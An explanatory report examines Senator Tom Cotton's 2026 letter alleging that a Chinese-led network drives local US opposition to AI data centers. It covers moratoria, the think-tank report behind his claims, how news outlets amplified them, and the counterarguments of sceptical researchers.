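# Senator Cotton's claim that China is behind opposition to US data centers

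## The dispute over data centers in the United States

In June 2026 Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the US Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to turn Americans against data centers, the large buildings of computers used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). In a letter to Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, Cotton (2026) cited reports that "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party" (CCP) was trying to manipulate US policy and public opinion on data centers. If Cotton is right, the CCP, which controls the Chinese state, has found a way to slow American AI by influencing town councils and county commissions. A false accusation, however, would cast suspicion on many residents whose complaints are their own and give the companies they are fighting a reason to ignore them. It is also possible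 that Chinese outlets are encouraging a movement that would have grown just as fast without them.

### What a data center is, and why neighbors object

A data center is a warehouse of computers, called servers, that store files, run websites and, increasingly, train and run AI models for people elsewhere. The biggest, which the industry calls hyperscale, hold thousands of servers and need a great deal of electricity and a steady supply of cooling water, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported in May that about 3,000 data centers operate in the United States, that about 700 more are under construction, and that the average capacity of a facility has more than quadrupled in a decade.

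The projects that developers want to build in New York give an idea of the scale. A release on the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* page puts 28 large data centers in the queue to connect to the state's grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts, which works out at nearly 350 each. A data center of that size, running at full load, would draw roughly as much power as 290,000 American homes use on average. (Projects in such queues often never get built, so the total is better read as a measure of developers' appetite than as a forecast.)

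Water use is harder to estimate because it depends on how the operator cools the building. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Evaporating water removes that heat with relatively little electricity, but the water can't be reused. A 300-megawatt site running at full capacity and cooled entirely by evaporation would lose close to 3 million gallons a day. A sealed loop with air-cooled radiators would lose very little water but use more electricity for fans and chillers. Residents and developers can therefore correctly quote very different water figures for buildings of the same size.

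The most common complaint is about electricity bills. When a very large customer joins the grid, the utility may need new power lines, substations and generating plants, and it normally recovers these costs through the rates that all its customers pay. The share of the recent rise in prices that comes from data centers is disputed. Developers have questioned whether they are to blame and have promised to pay for their own energy, as Portuondo reported in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (2026). Cotton concedes in his letter that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources.

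Other objections concern how data centers affect the people who live near them. Cooling fans hum day and night, and operators keep rows of backup generators, usually diesel, for when the grid fails. Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) describes a draft law in Memphis that listed generators, substations, battery storage, cooling equipment and water among the things a large data center may bring. The sites take up land that residents often know as farms or woods.

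Residents also resent how the deals are made. Developers commonly ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements while the companies secure land and power, so residents may first hear of a project when most of it is settled. By then "cement is already in the ground," according to The Real News Network's *In a divided country, U.S. residents agree on one thing*, in which Mitch Jones of the campaign group Food & Water Watch called construction and operations a black box. Tax breaks add to the resentment. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. In WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026), Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies, said that lawmakers in many states were considering legislation to pause or end such subsidies.

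A data center can still appeal to a poor town. A $550 million data center planned for a shuttered paper mill in Jay, Maine, was expected to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and to replace a mill that had supplied about 22 percent of the town's tax base, according to the Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits from one developer. But data centers typically create far more temporary jobs than permanent ones, and opponents emphasize this.

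### How a project gets approved, and how a moratorium stops it

Local governments make most of the decisions about where data centers can be built. States let cities and counties control land use through zoning, the maps and rules that determine what owners may build where. If the rules allow data centers "by right" in a zone, a developer whose plans meet the written standards is entitled to a permit, and neighbors have little say. If data centers are a "special" or "conditional" use, the developer must apply for permission for each project, commission site and noise studies, and go through public hearings before officials vote. Many counties have moved data centers from the first category to the second, including Loudoun County, Virginia, the best-known cluster of data centers in the country, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*. Some towns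 have effectively banned data centers by removing them from the list of permitted uses. A developer may also need environmental permits from the state and a connection agreement with the utility, and a refusal at any of these stages can stop a project.

A moratorium is a temporary halt at the start of this process, during which a local government will not accept or approve certain applications. Officials use the time to study the effects and write permanent rules. Moratoriums usually last six to twelve months, according to *Moratorium Nation*, an online inventory of them. In Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, the city may not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for new or expanded data centers, which delays developers without refusing their projects. In November 2026, the council voted 5–0 to extend the halt to June 30, 2027.

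Moratoria often exempt existing projects. Charlotte, North Carolina, voted unanimously in June 2026 for a 150-day pause that exempted them, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Permanent bans are much rarer. The National League of Cities tracker described in that article had recorded only three by August: Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri.

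Data center moratoriums predate the AI boom. The *Moratorium Nation* inventory begins with a handful of measures in Washington state in 2018, aimed at cryptocurrency mining. It shows almost nothing more until 2023, then a sharp rise in 2025 and a much steeper one in early 2026, when developers began proposing large campuses in places that had no zoning rules for them. By September, officials from Alaska to Florida were adopting restrictions before any developer had proposed a project, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

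### How many moratoria there are

In May 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a count by Good Jobs First of more than 54 local moratoria. The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI), the Washington think tank whose May report is the main source for Cotton's letter, gives the same number. That count is far out of date. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or banned data centers, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

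The number has grown since spring, but part of the apparent ninefold jump in five months comes from more thorough counting. No central register exists, and the totals depend heavily on who is counting and what they include. In August the National League of Cities listed at least 76 local governments, some of which had only attempted a moratorium, while Georgia Tech researchers had found almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone. The same month, the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a tally by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws, including some that restrict data centers without halting them. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), from a company that sells data on local government meetings, gives the highest figure, 632 jurisdictions by September 10. "About 500" is a fair working number for the autumn of 2026.

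Voters have also favored tighter controls on data centers. They did so in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on the subject decided in 2026 by November 4, the day after the midterm elections, according to figures from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia that Greenwood reported.

Legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states by August, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), but only New York had imposed a statewide halt on data center construction. Texas instead stopped new data center connections to its grid until an audit was complete. In Congress, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop new AI data centers nationwide, but few expect it to pass.

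### Maine and New York

Maine came close to becoming the first state with a statewide moratorium on data centers. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, an 18-month freeze on permits for data centers larger than 20 megawatts that would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, vetoed it on April 24. Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed this one if it had exempted the paper-mill project in Jay. Nearly every Democratic legislator had backed the bill, but supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On the same day, Mills signed a separate law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives and promised to create a council to study their effects.

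New York's legislature passed its own one-year moratorium on June 4, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would stop the state's environmental agency from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but would exempt projects already under construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*. It would also require developers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources.

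Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill that summer. On July 14 she instead issued an executive order with a higher threshold. It pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more until a state agency finishes studying their effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes. The governor's office said that an order was quicker than settling the details with legislators and that Hochul might still sign the bill, according to Hughes's *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026).

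Dalban reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) that on December 2 the moratorium bill passed by the legislature had not yet reached the governor, and supporters were rallying for a signature. New York's statewide moratorium, the country's first, therefore still depends on the governor's order, which a governor can withdraw.

### Why Washington sees China in a zoning dispute

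Training and running advanced AI takes specialized chips and a lot of electricity. American companies lead in designing the chips, and the US government restricts their sale to China, but China adds power plants much faster than the United States does. On this view, the United States is weakest at getting large buildings approved, built and connected to the grid, and every month of delay reduces its lead. The Trump administration has called faster building essential to staying ahead of rivals such as China, the Miami Herald reported. In his letter, Cotton ties the AI advantage to economic strength, diplomacy, national security and military power. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made a similar appeal in a letter to the administration six days before Cotton's, and spoke of "how serious of a fight we are in."

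The argument gives Beijing a plausible motive for encouraging American opposition, but it does not show that Beijing has done so. It also tends to overstate how much local moratoria have affected construction so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the bans had delayed only 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with the 38 gigawatts that the industry expects to bring online in 2027. McGuireWoods gives a more alarming estimate of $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects, but the two figures may be closer than they look because a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs tens of billions of dollars. Neither figure includes projects that developers decided not to propose.

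### Influence and nonprofit money: the terms

Accusations of foreign influence often fail to distinguish between activities that differ in seriousness. Overt influence is persuasion with a visible foreign source. It usually comes through state media, which are news outlets that a government owns or controls, such as China's Xinhua news agency, the newspaper *China Daily* and the broadcaster CGTN. If *China Daily* runs an article about angry residents in Virginia, readers can see who published it and discount it for that reason. Covert influence hides its source, for example through a network of fake accounts posing as those residents or a secret payment to an American commentator. Either kind can spread true or false information. A fake account may, for instance, post an accurate electricity price.

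Money is harder to classify, because much of it moves through nonprofit organizations that can lawfully keep some of their donors private. The two main kinds are named after the parts of the tax code that exempt them. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, a category that includes universities, foundations and most environmental groups. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it may not support or oppose candidates and may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group. It may lobby for its cause without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity, but its donors get no deduction. Many organizations run one of each under similar names.

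Neither 501(c)(3) nor 501(c)(4) organizations generally have to publish their donors' names. Private foundations, a type of 501(c)(3), do have to, and both kinds of organization must list their larger grants to other US organizations in annual returns that anyone can read. A researcher can therefore often follow money from a foundation to the group that spends it. Researchers usually can't trace money back past a 501(c)(4), which since 2020 has not had to give most donors' names even to the tax authorities. Politicians call money from undisclosed donors "dark money," as Interior Secretary Doug Burgum did in May 2026 when he claimed that some of the opposition to data centers was "foreign-sourced."

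Foreigners may not give to American candidates, but they may give to either kind of nonprofit. So a foreign donation to a group that campaigns against data centers is not in itself illegal, and it is not covert if the donor announces it. If the donor also directs the group's work, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), the 1938 law on political work for foreign principals, may apply.

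## What Cotton's letter says and where its claims come from

Cotton's letter to Blanche is four paragraphs long. A senator can ask the Justice Department to investigate, but the department doesn't have to do so or even reply. The request carried weight because Cotton chairs the Intelligence Committee and sees classified material that most members of Congress don't. He also sent a copy to John Ratcliffe, the CIA director. But Cotton cites no intelligence in the letter. Its two footnotes are to a BPI report published three weeks earlier and a 2023 *New York Times* investigation.

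Everything Cotton offers in support of his claims is already public, so outsiders can check it. The committee may also have secret material that it couldn't quote in a public letter, but Cotton doesn't hint at any.

### The claims

After making his main accusation, of a CCP-led network, Cotton grants that Americans' concerns about energy and resources are valid and writes that "we should implement common sense regulations and legislation" to protect communities. He objects to foreign adversaries who "extort these fears" (he presumably meant "exploit"). Earlier in the year, Cotton had introduced the DATA Act of 2026, which would loosen regulation so that data centers and other heavy electricity users could build power systems separate from the consumer grid, according to Fox News.

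Cotton then turns to Neville Roy Singham, an American who sold the technology company Thoughtworks in 2017, lives in Shanghai and funds a group of left-wing nonprofits and media outlets in the United States. Cotton writes that this network has produced content opposing American AI infrastructure for years, and that "various investigations" have found that the Chinese government is its "ultimate paymaster." He adds that Beijing meanwhile promotes AI at home.

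Cotton writes that "foreign-funded charitable entities tied to this campaign" have reportedly given more than $2 billion to US advocacy organizations, and that a "significant portion" went to groups driving the campaign against data centers. He also objects to a panel on the dangers of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted on April 29, at which two of the four speakers had ties to the Chinese government.

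Finally, Cotton notes that congressional committees are already reviewing several of these matters, but that nobody in "the network" has been charged under FARA. He asks for "a full investigation into these matters," which is a very broad request. He doesn't identify a particular payment or instruction from Beijing for prosecutors to investigate. Read literally, "these matters" also include a senator's public event and donations that foreigners may lawfully make.

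### What lies behind them

Most of the letter comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) report *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), by Sam Lyman, BPI's head of research. Cotton doesn't name BPI in the body of the letter and refers to its work only as "alarming reports" and "a recent report." Some of the wording is nearly identical. Lyman and Cotton both write that "two of the four panelists were Chinese government affiliates," and their sentences about the lack of FARA charges match closely. The letter therefore isn't an independent check on the report, though congressional offices often borrow from think tanks and there is nothing improper about it.

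| Cotton's claim | Source | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| The CCP leads a network of foreign actors working against data centers | BPI, first footnote | Three streams of influence; no finding on whether they coordinate |
| Singham is under US government scrutiny for his Communist ties | *New York Times*, second footnote | A 2023 investigation of Singham-funded groups and Chinese propaganda |
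| Singham's network has opposed US AI infrastructure for years | BPI | Publications since 2021, mostly about chip export controls |
| "Various investigations" found that Beijing is the "ultimate paymaster" | BPI | An accusation by police in India |
| Foreign-funded charities gave US advocacy groups more than $2 billion | BPI | Grants from six foreign-tied sources; the main donors named are Swiss and British |
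| Two Sanders panelists were Chinese government affiliates | BPI | The panelists' posts and media appearances; nothing on how Sanders chose them |
| Tsinghua University is a "crown jewel" of military-civil fusion | None given | BPI mentions only that one panelist is a professor there |
| No entity in "the network" has faced FARA charges | BPI | The same statement, about Singham's network alone |

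Cotton goes furthest beyond his source with the words "led by." Lyman describes articles and videos from Chinese and Russian state media, the output of Singham-funded groups, and grants from wealthy Europeans, and argues that all three push toward the same policy. But he writes that "whether the streams formally coordinate" is a question for FARA enforcement, the tax authorities and the intelligence community. If the CCP leads a network that includes all three, they must coordinate in some way, and Lyman hasn't shown that they do. His language is looser elsewhere, as when he calls the Sanders panel "the culmination of an influence campaign." Cotton's reliance on Lyman is also a little circular, because Lyman leaves the question of coordination partly to the intelligence agencies, which Cotton's committee oversees.

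Cotton's "for years" is true of Singham's network in general but misleading about data centers. Lyman's evidence begins with a 2021 paper by Tricontinental, a Singham-funded think tank, on American efforts to restrict China's access to semiconductors. A 2023 newsletter and a March 2026 study also dealt with chips. Lyman cites only one dated publication from the network that opposes data centers themselves, a January 2026 article by CodePink, an antiwar group whose co-founder, Jodie Evans, is married to Singham. The article criticized two Meta sites, in Louisiana and Wyoming. CodePink may well have campaigned against data centers before then, but Lyman doesn't document it.

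According to Lyman, the phrase "ultimate paymaster" comes from a chargesheet that the Delhi Police filed in 2024 in a case against NewsClick, an Indian news site in Singham's network. A chargesheet is the document in which Indian police set out their accusations for a court before any trial. In his conclusion, Lyman writes that the payments to the Indian network "were judicially identified" as Chinese government money, but he cites only the chargesheet for this. Cotton's letter presents this one police force's accusation as something that "various investigations have found." The nearest American equivalent in Lyman's report is a 2025 letter by Jason Smith, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee. Smith called one Singham-funded group, the People's Forum, "a likely CCP-funded propaganda arm," but Cotton's letter leaves out the word "likely."

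The *New York Times* investigation, published in August 2023, has a better reputation than either BPI or the Delhi Police, but it concerns earlier and different disputes. It described a financial network that used American nonprofits to spread Chinese talking points, and it noted that none of Singham's nonprofits had registered under FARA, according to FAIR's *NYT Reveals That a Tech Mogul Likes China* (2023). (FAIR, a left-leaning media watchdog, thought the article resembled McCarthyism.) The investigation's examples included attacks on Hong Kong democracy activists, denials of forced labor in Xinjiang and praise for Chinese lending in Africa, according to Robertson's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind AI Data Center Pushback in the U.S* (2026). The investigation supports some of what Cotton writes about Singham, but it came out before most of the local fights over data centers began,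 so it can't show that Singham or anyone else is behind them.

### Whose $2 billion?

Many readers of Cotton's letter will think the $2 billion is Chinese, though he never writes that. Lyman attributes the money to "foreign-tied charitable vehicles" and immediately names two sources, the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation of the British billionaire Alan Parker. Cotton repeats the total but leaves out the names and nationalities. His sentence about the $2 billion directly follows a paragraph about Chinese government money, and it ties the charities to "this campaign," which he has already described as led by the CCP.

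Masley points out in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that Lyman doesn't claim the European donors work for Beijing. Masley is a blogger who disagrees with the campaign against data centers but doubts that China had much to do with it. The total comes from Americans for Public Trust, a conservative watchdog that added up grants from six foreign-tied sources. Masley says most of the grants were spread over about ten years and went to hundreds of organizations working on climate, conservation, health and other causes.

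Lyman doesn't put a number on the "significant portion" that reached opponents of data centers. The closest figure in his report is $39 million, which foreign donors gave to 12 organizations that now oppose data centers. That is about 2 percent of $2 billion. The figure leaves out other opponents with foreign donors, so the true share could be higher. But it counts all the foreign money those 12 groups received, whatever it was for, so the amount meant for fighting data centers could be much lower.

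The last paragraph of Cotton's letter adds to the confusion. Lyman's remark about the lack of FARA charges refers to Singham's groups, but "the network" in the letter could mean either those groups or the wider set of foreign actors from the opening, which seems to include the European foundations.

### One report, several warnings

Others made the argument before Lyman. According to Robertson, Brett Guthrie, the House committee chairman who wrote to the administration in June, suggested in March that China might use America's free press to turn people against data centers. In April the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative news site, published an article on hostile coverage of American data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian outlets. Robertson found that Lyman used the same set of Chinese state-media examples, and criticized his report for lacking rigorous independent investigation.

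In June the report reached Congress twice within a week, first in Guthrie's letter of June 4 and then in Cotton's. Guthrie's letter also cited a report from Power the Future, a nonprofit that advocates for fossil fuels, according to Techstrong.it. Portuondo reported that Guthrie and other House Republicans said there was "strong evidence" of China-linked campaigns. The two committee chairs and the think tank relied on much of the same evidence, so they should not be counted as three separate sources.

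On December 3, 2026, Representative Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, also asked the Justice Department to investigate CCP links to a campaign against a $5 billion data center project in Maryland, according to *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links to anti-data center* (Zimmermann, 2026).

### How news outlets reported the letter

Several outlets made the accusation stronger than Cotton had. Fox News, which obtained the letter exclusively, told readers that he wanted an investigation of "a covert campaign linked to China." Cotton doesn't use the word "covert" in the letter or write that anyone hid a payment. The word "kneecap" in Fox's story comes from a statement Cotton gave the outlet, not from the letter: "they want to kneecap our processing power to win the AI race."

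The next day The Washington Times (2026) reported, citing Cotton, that China was engaged in "a covert influence campaign," and wrote that he had "disclosed" it. Because Cotton heads the Intelligence Committee, "disclosed" sounds as if he had made secret information public. Much further down, the article explains that he was relying on published reports.

The same day, June 10, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had banned a group of accounts whose operators posed as Americans and posted complaints about data centers. The accounts were probably run by a private Chinese firm. Cotton's letter doesn't mention them. The Washington Times covered the letter and the OpenAI announcement in one article, so readers could easily take OpenAI's findings as confirmation of Cotton's claims about Singham and foreign charities. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026)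 described those findings as being about fake social media accounts, not funding for activists.

The word "covert" also doesn't fit well with the report Cotton relied on. Lyman writes of his three streams that "none of this is hidden," because state outlets publish under their own names and much of the money appears in tax filings and published lists of grants. But BPI later gathered this report and a sequel under the title *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, and "psy-op," short for psychological operation, suggests much more stealth.

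The *Washington Free Beacon*'s *Notorious, China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign* drops the hedging and states as fact that Singham "works hand in glove" with the CCP and is using nonprofits to stir up opposition to data centers. *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), the press release from Cotton's office, does something similar to a lesser extent. Its summary above the letter refers to "the efforts of foreign adversaries, including Communist China," without the qualification that reports had alleged them.

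The wire service IANS, in *US Senator seeks probe into China-linked AI campaign*, stayed closer to the text and attributed the accusation to reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026) was more cautious than Cotton, writing that a foreign network "could be attempting" what he had written it "is attempting." But it also reported that, according to Cotton, Singham's nonprofits had directed money to domestic groups fighting data centers. Cotton accuses those nonprofits of producing content, while his claim about money going to advocacy groups concerns the foreign-funded charities. Ordinary readers probably merged the two claims as well, since a trade reporter working from the letter did.

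Cotton declined to comment further to Broadband Breakfast. Sanders told the outlet that Cotton should visit "small Republican towns," where he said residents were unhappy about higher power bills and damage to the local environment.

### BPI and Sam Lyman

BPI promotes Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, and says its mission is to "guide America through the rise of Bitcoin." It has worked with Congress and federal agencies since 2021. By early December 2026, it had renamed itself the Finney Foundation for Open Technology and added work on open-source AI and encrypted messaging, with Bitcoin still a main focus, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Policy Institute*.

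A Bitcoin group has practical reasons to care about data centers. Companies "mine" bitcoin, earning new coins by running warehouses full of computers day and night, so they need the same cheap power and permissive zoning as AI companies. Several large miners have begun converting their sites to AI. The earliest moratoria targeted miners, and a local ban on large computing sites today could easily apply to them too.

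Most of the Bitcoin Policy Institute's (BPI's) funding sources are not public. Citation Needed, a project by the writer Molly White that tracks the crypto industry's political spending, lists BPI's donors as undisclosed, which is lawful for a 501(c)(3). Two backers are known. OpenSats, a charity that supports open-source Bitcoin software, gave BPI $250,000, according to Kindora's *Open Sats Initiative Inc*, and Xapo Bank, a private bank based in Gibraltar, supported its program to educate British policymakers. When announcing that program, BPI said that it takes no direction from industry and that funders have no say over its conclusions.

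BPI's lobbying arm, BPI Action, is a 501(c)(4) co-chaired by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Tim Ryan and the Republican David McIntosh. McIntosh also launched an allied super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that openly aims to elect Republicans, according to Citation Needed.

Lyman joined BPI in March 2026, about ten weeks before the report came out. He had been a senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Before that, he was director of public policy at Riot Platforms, a large Bitcoin miner that BPI describes as a "digital assets and AI infrastructure company." Earlier, he wrote speeches for the president of the US Chamber of Commerce and for Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican. When Lyman entered the Treasury in 2025, he reported $343,000 in salary and bonus from Riot, along with Riot stock and bitcoin each worth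 between $15,001 and $50,000, according to ProPublica's *Samuel Lyman*. That filing doesn't show what he has owned since. According to Robertson, Bessent also criticized the Sanders panel, complaining on X that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals" to tell the United States how to regulate AI. Lyman's report opens with that panel.

The report's publisher and author both come from an industry that would benefit if the moratoria failed. That is a reason to check their work, but it doesn't by itself show that they got anything wrong. BPI discloses Lyman's time at Riot in the biography printed under the report. Much of the evidence also comes from public documents, such as the Wyss Foundation's list of grants, whose figures don't depend on BPI's interests.

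Lyman's interests matter more where he interprets the documents. For instance, Sanders introduced the moratorium bill 107 days after more than 230 groups sent Congress a letter calling for a moratorium, and Lyman treats the speed as a sign of coordinated advocacy. Sanders could just as well have acted quickly because he agreed with the letter. Lyman doesn't mention that possibility, though an author with no stake in the outcome might have.

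His first recommendation is that Congress require 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) groups to disclose foreign funding for their policy work. BPI and its lobbying arm would also have to comply.

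## Three views of foreign influence on the opposition

Sam Lyman wrote the report behind Cotton's letter, and the blogger Andy Masley went through it claim by claim. Both think that Beijing has reason to want fewer American data centers, that Chinese state media criticize them, and that most opponents are Americans with their own complaints. They disagree about how much the foreign influence matters. Other writers worry less about the size of any Chinese campaign than about how officials' talk of one will affect ordinary opponents.

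### A foreign campaign is slowing American AI

Lyman's argument in the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) report starts with China's motive. A 2017 Chinese government plan aimed to make the country the world's "primary" center of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2018 Xi Jinping, China's leader, called AI an "important strategic handhold" in global competition over science and technology. Lyman believes that whichever country builds the most computing power will set the standards for everyone else, so the choice is "between American AI or Chinese AI." If he is right, China benefits whenever a US county rejects a data center.

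The three streams of influence in his report, which he calls "vectors," have different roles. State media show what Beijing wants foreigners to read, such as a March 2026 *China Daily* article on soaring American electricity bills. Singham's groups supply American voices, and the European billionaires' foundations supply most of the money.

Lyman links this money to town councils through several steps. Two American nonprofits, the AI Now Institute and MediaJustice, published guides to fighting data centers in December 2025 and January 2026. Lyman writes that the kind of local groups these guides are meant for can get support from a climate fund whose parent organization has received money from Hansjörg Wyss, one of those billionaires. In his words, "the intellectual layer is domestic while the deployment layer touches the foreign money." He counts local moratoria among the campaign's successes,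 but he doesn't show how foreign money or media produced any particular one.

Lyman points out that Chinese state media warn Americans that data centers drive up power bills, while the Chinese government pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers. "The asymmetry is what gives the operation away," he writes. On this reading, Beijing can't sincerely believe that data centers are bad for a country, so its warnings must have another purpose, most obviously to slow a rival.

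Lyman argues that all three streams lead to a national moratorium, though he leaves open whether they are coordinated. He also writes that Americans have "legitimate concerns about water use, energy costs, and grid capacity" that deserve serious local debate. He argues for disclosure because residents in that debate can't properly judge an advocacy group's advice unless they know who pays for it. This is the most persuasive part of the report, because it holds even if Beijing directs nobody. A voter might reasonably want to know that a Swiss foundation supports a group testifying at a zoning hearing, just as they might want to know who pays the developer's consultants.

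China has also tried something similar before. According to Masley, fake accounts run from China posed as Texans in 2022 and opposed rare-earth processing plants in Texas and Oklahoma, claiming they would cause cancer and birth defects. The Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* argues that CCP operations have long targeted state and local audiences to discourage American growth and production. Such operations are well suited to disputes over data centers, because a few dozen angry people can fill a local hearing room.

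Politicians who share Lyman's view tend to put it more strongly. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said at a Breitbart News event in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money." In television interviews Masley collected, Burgum called the data center buildout an arms race with China, described some of the opposition as "geo-targeted" propaganda, and said the debate was "bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda." He named no donor in the remarks Masley quotes. At the Breitbart event, Burgum also said "the people who used to fight on climate change have shifted," according to Portuondo. That remark fits the skeptics' account at least as well as his own, because climate groups could have moved on to data centers without any foreigner asking them to.

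Cotton takes this view in his letter, as do several Republican committee chairs in their statements. Brett Guthrie said that Americans "deserve to know who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign," which assumes the existence of a campaign that his own letter asked the administration to investigate. Jason Smith accused American nonprofits of taking Chinese money and stirring up opposition to data centers, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). When asked in June whether he worried that China was funding the movement, President Trump said he didn't, because "they do things to us, and we do things to them." By August he was saying that "a big part of it is China."

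Lyman also cites two Democratic senators as critics of the moratorium bill in Congress. Mark Warner of Virginia called it "idiocy" that would give China the edge, and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First." Both remarks are about who would benefit from a moratorium, but in the words Lyman quotes, neither senator accuses the bill's supporters of taking foreign money or direction.

Industry groups claim less than Burgum does. Steve DelBianco, head of the tech trade association NetChoice, told Axios that Americans already have "AI anxiety for a variety of reasons," which leaves them susceptible to disinformation about data centers. The groups believe China and its proxies are behind many of the hostile posts they track, but admit they can't say exactly how many. Some commentators have gone further than Lyman's findings. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations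 are fueling the anti-data center movement* credits him with showing that much of the pushback is "not entirely organic." BPI itself called American opposition "real and mostly homegrown" in a second report, published in June.

### Foreign interest is real but its effect is small

Masley begins by arguing that opposition to data centers was predictable even without China. He writes that if someone had told him in 2011 about a new industry with large emissions, billionaire owners, and huge buildings that use as much power as cities but serve customers who live elsewhere, he would have predicted that his college classmates would be furious. American electricity use barely grew in the 2010s, so people who generally disliked new building and energy use had little to protest against until data centers provided a target.

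Masley admits that he is relying on intuition when he says he would have expected the backlash, and such claims are easy to make in hindsight. But he also traces some of the movement's arguments to American sources. His best example is water. Google searches for "AI water" first spiked in May 2025, when Bloomberg and then *The New York Times* published articles on the subject, and he says that people who raise the issue with him often cite one of the two. He also compares data centers with renewable energy. About 30 percent of proposed wind and solar projects fail, partly because of local opposition, which can be explained without a Chinese campaign. He hasn't worked out whether data centers fail more often, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

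Masley accepts that there is foreign activity. He describes the Singham network as aligned with the CCP and capable of influencing some American debates, and he agrees that the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small party whose leaders overlap with those of Singham-funded groups, played a leading part in at least one local fight. He supports further investigation, but objects that officials talk as though they already had strong evidence of a significant effect. He takes the same view of the rare-earth case, since the security firm Mandiant found that the fake Texans got little engagement. Masley supports data center construction, so a Chinese plot would be a convenient explanation for him, which gives his rejection of it some weight.

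Researchers who study China or online influence have mostly reached similar conclusions. Masley cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who told WIRED that BPI's examples don't resemble documented Chinese influence campaigns. Darren Linvill, who tracks such campaigns at Clemson University, told Michigan Public that China tends to care more about what foreigners think of China than about what Americans think of their neighbors. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he saw no need for them when so many real people were already complaining.

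According to the Ford School's *Green*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that a Chinese campaign would take immense resources and coordination, which an adversary could put to better use. That is a good reason to doubt that China created a movement of this size, but a weaker reason to doubt that it used modest resources to encourage one. Several people have found attempts of that kind. After Masley published his review, for instance, Walker's *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported on roughly 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm.

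ChinaTalk's *Blaming China for Datacenter NIMBYism Is Cope* (NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard") accepts that someone in the Chinese system thought these stories worth pushing, but compares the episode to Russia's Facebook ads in the 2016 election. Russia did buy the ads, but many voters had their own reasons for rejecting Hillary Clinton. The newsletter takes other Chinese activities in the United States more seriously, including harassing dissidents and cultivating influential people. It argues that developers could win towns over by sharing the proceeds. A 1.6-gigawatt data center planned for DeForest, Wisconsin, might have brought its operator about $3 billion a year in revenue, so paying each of the village's 11,500 residents $10,000 a year would have taken less than 4 percent of it.

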